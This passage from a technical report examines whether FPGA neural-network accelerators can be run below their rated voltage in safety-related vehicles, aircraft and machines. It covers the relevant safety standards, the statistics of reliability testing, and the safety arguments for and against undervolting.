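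Taheri's proposed reliability measure for neural networks has a similar limitation for undervolting. It estimates the chance of losing accuracy over a device's life from the probability that a bit flips during a given interval. This suits errors caused by radiation, but in an undervolted chip a weak memory cell may already hold the wrong value when the machine is switched on.

### A wrong answer and a malfunction

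Even a network that is working perfectly makes mistakes. ResNet50 misclassified about 31% of the test photographs with the ZCU102 at its rated voltage. ISO 26262 doesn't cover such mistakes because, according to the scope of ISO's draft, it addresses hazards from malfunctions, not the normal performance of a system. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle system works as built but isn't good enough.

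Errors caused by low voltage are malfunctions, even when they look exactly like the network's ordinary mistakes. Unchanged accuracy is therefore poor evidence under ISO 26262, because average accuracy combines both kinds of error. Comparing the outputs bit by bit with those at the rated voltage, as was done for the graph classifier, would provide much better evidence.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers weaknesses in what the AI in a road vehicle has learned, as well as systematic errors and random hardware faults. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report also published in 2024, sorts AI technologies into three classes according to whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to them fully, only with extra measures, or not at all. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a more formal specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

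### Aircraft and the EU AI Act

Aviation comes closest to a direct rule on undervolting. DO-254, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2000, sets out how thoroughly a company must design and verify airborne electronics, with five levels based on how serious a failure would be. European and American regulators have added guidance, and Europe's AMC 20-152A requires a company that uses a complex off-the-shelf device outside its manufacturer's limits to establish the device's reliability and technical suitability for the task. A Zynq chip, with its ready-made processors, would probably count at least partly as such a device. These rules therefore don't forbid undervolting in an aircraft, but the company has to prove that the chip is reliable and suitable at the lower voltage.

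Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible solutions. An AI system is high-risk if, for example, it is a safety component of a lift or medical device that needs outside approval under EU law. A company that knowingly runs its accelerator at a voltage where errors occur would find it hard to argue that the system is as resilient as possible. Removing part of the guardband is easier to defend, provided the company can show that enough remains. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU has to take its requirements into account when it writes new rules for them.

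As adopted, the Act applies to such safety components from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as 2 August 2028. A manufacturer should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

### How much testing would be enough?

Suppose an engineer runs 10,000 images through an undervolted accelerator and every result is correct. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the engineer can be 95% confident the error rate is below that. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the 95% upper limit after n tests without a failure is about 3/n.

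A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 108,000 images an hour, so a test with a limit of 3 errors in 10,000 images would allow about 32 errors an hour. Showing that the rate is below one error an hour requires 324,000 correct results, or three hours of video.

The strictest automotive limit, 10 FIT, is much harder to test. Showing a failure rate below it with 95% confidence takes about 300 million hours of operation without a failure, which would take a thousand boards running day and night 34 years. The result would also hold only for the voltage, temperatures and design tested, and recompiling the FPGA design could change its critical paths.

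The rule of three applies equally to the number of chips tested. If 3,000 boards all work at a given voltage, an engineer can be 95% confident that no more than one board in 1,000 would fail. If only three boards are tested and all work, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 63% on the failure rate, so most of a production run could still fail.

These calculations also assume the tests are independent, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. A weak memory cell behaves much the same in every run, so repeating the same images on the same chip adds very little information. A shorter test on many chips, including cold and old ones, would provide more information than a very long test on one.

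Field use could provide far more operating hours than a laboratory. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 accepts a "proven in use" argument, but for ASIL D it requires about 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident. Those hours must come from the same product under comparable conditions, so years of successful driving with the chip at 0.85 V don't count as evidence for running it at 0.57 V.

Rare failures also add up across a large fleet. AMD's *Reliability Estimation* explains that 1,000 units together have 1,000 times the failure rate of one. So 100,000 machines that each meet the 10 FIT limit would, if they all ran continuously, average one dangerous failure every 1,000 hours, or about one every six weeks. Each owner's chance of being affected would still be very small.

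### Can engineers speed up the test?

Since heat doesn't reveal low-voltage faults, an engineer might instead lower the voltage further, count the errors there, and estimate how rare they would be at the intended setting. On the VC707, the memory fault rate seemed to fall about fivefold with every 10 mV increase in voltage. If that trend continued, raising the voltage by about 86 mV would reduce the fault rate by a factor of a million.

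This is a promising way to choose a margin, but the trend comes from the range where faults are common enough to count. Nobody has shown that the trend holds at rates of one in a million or one in a billion, where unusual chips and sudden voltage dips may cause most of the failures. Logic faults also depend on the data, so they would need their own measurements.

Injecting faults is another way to gather evidence quickly. Taheri surveyed 139 papers from 2017 to 2022 on the reliability of neural networks, and most of them used fault injection. Buccellato and colleagues compared faults injected in software with configuration bits changed on a real board, a Kria KV260 running AMD's DPU. Across 14 networks, the hardware tests revealed critical weaknesses that the software tests missed. These were not low-voltage faults, but simulation missed the graph classifier's hang in the same way.

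AMD supplies the DPU in a form that conceals its internal design, so Buccellato and colleagues had to work out from the configuration data which parts of the chip it occupied. A company that buys the DPU can't easily identify its control registers or check which of them would fail first at a lower voltage.

### The best safety argument for undervolting

Given these limits on testing, the best safety argument relies on a separate checker rather than on proof that the undervolted accelerator is reliable. The checker is simpler than the accelerator and runs at its rated voltage on a separate chip with its own regulator. It limits what the accelerator can make the machine do, so that the accelerator can't cause harm on its own. If results stop arriving or fail a check, the checker switches to a safe fallback, such as slowing down, hovering or using a simpler controller.

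ISO 26262 lets a company assign the whole safety requirement to the checker and develop the accelerator to ordinary quality standards, as long as the accelerator can't interfere with the checker. The failure-rate limit then applies to the checker and fallback, whose chips run within their data-sheet limits. The accelerator's errors mainly affect how often the machine has to switch to the fallback.

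Undervolting may make some machines safer by extending their battery life, which might matter in a search drone or an emergency monitoring system. A camera system whose FPGA draws 12.6 W would run for about four hours on a 50 watt-hour backup battery, ignoring its other electronics. At 0.715 V, it would run for about 5.6 hours if power scales with V².

Less heat also slows wear. For chips run within their data-sheet voltage, Texas Instruments calls temperature the most important variable in electromigration, the gradual movement of metal in a chip's wiring. By Xilinx's formula, cooling a chip from 70 to 55 °C reduces its rate of permanent failures by about two-thirds, from 35 to 12 failures per billion hours (FIT). That reduction is small enough in absolute terms that even very rare low-voltage errors could outweigh it.

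The argument works well when the checker can verify on its own that a command is safe. For example, a drone's microcontroller can reject a command that would tilt the drone too far. The argument is much weaker for perception. If the accelerator misses a pedestrian, its output looks like that of an empty road, and a simple checker can't detect the error. Checksums can confirm the arithmetic, but they miss some control faults. A second sensor that detects obstacles without the network, such as radar, would catch more of the accelerator's errors.

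The fallback also has to be safe at the rate the machine uses it. Braking may be a reasonable response to a fault that occurs once in ten years, but if low-voltage errors cause sudden braking every hour on a motorway, the braking is itself a hazard. The designer therefore needs a low error rate even if the checker catches every error.

### The best safety argument against it

The most convincing objection to running a chip below its rated voltage is that chips approved for low voltage save nearly as much power. AMD's 0.72 V grades save 28% of dynamic power, compared with 29% in the earlier margin budget for individually tested boards, although the clock may have to be somewhat slower. Using the individually tested boards instead would extend the camera system's backup battery life from 5.5 hours to 5.6, but the company would lose AMD's guarantee and probably its safety certificate.

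Saving much more would mean adjusting the voltage continuously. In the margin budget, this reached 0.65 V and saved 42%, but 0.65 V is below the voltage at which AMD warns of lost configuration data. The controller that adjusts the voltage would also become part of the safety case. A safety assessor is likely to ask why the company didn't choose the approved grade, and saving another 14 percentage points is a weak reason if a failure could injure someone.

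Undervolting also gives many machines the same weakness. Random wear usually affects one chip at a time, but one incorrect voltage table in a software update could push a whole fleet below its voltage limit. The machines might pass their tests in summer and start to fail in the first cold week of winter. Extra copies of the accelerator in each machine would not help much, because the update would reach every copy.

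This objection is weaker for a machine that already contains an ordinary -2E chip, since replacing the chip may be too expensive. It doesn't apply if the accelerator's output has no effect on safety, for example when a satellite sorts cloudy pictures from clear ones. Errors there would lose data but injure no one, although the operator would still have to make sure a hang can't affect the satellite's other systems.

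### Is anyone using undervolted FPGAs in safety-related products?

None of the deployed products described earlier, including STW's controller for working machines and Subaru's driver-assistance system, is known to run its FPGA below the data-sheet voltage.

The lack of known examples is only weak evidence that nobody does it, because companies rarely publish their supply voltages and safety certifiers keep their files confidential. A buyer can ask the supplier for the voltage at the chip's supply pins and compare it with the rated range for that exact grade, since a product advertised as "low-voltage" may be using one of AMD's approved settings.
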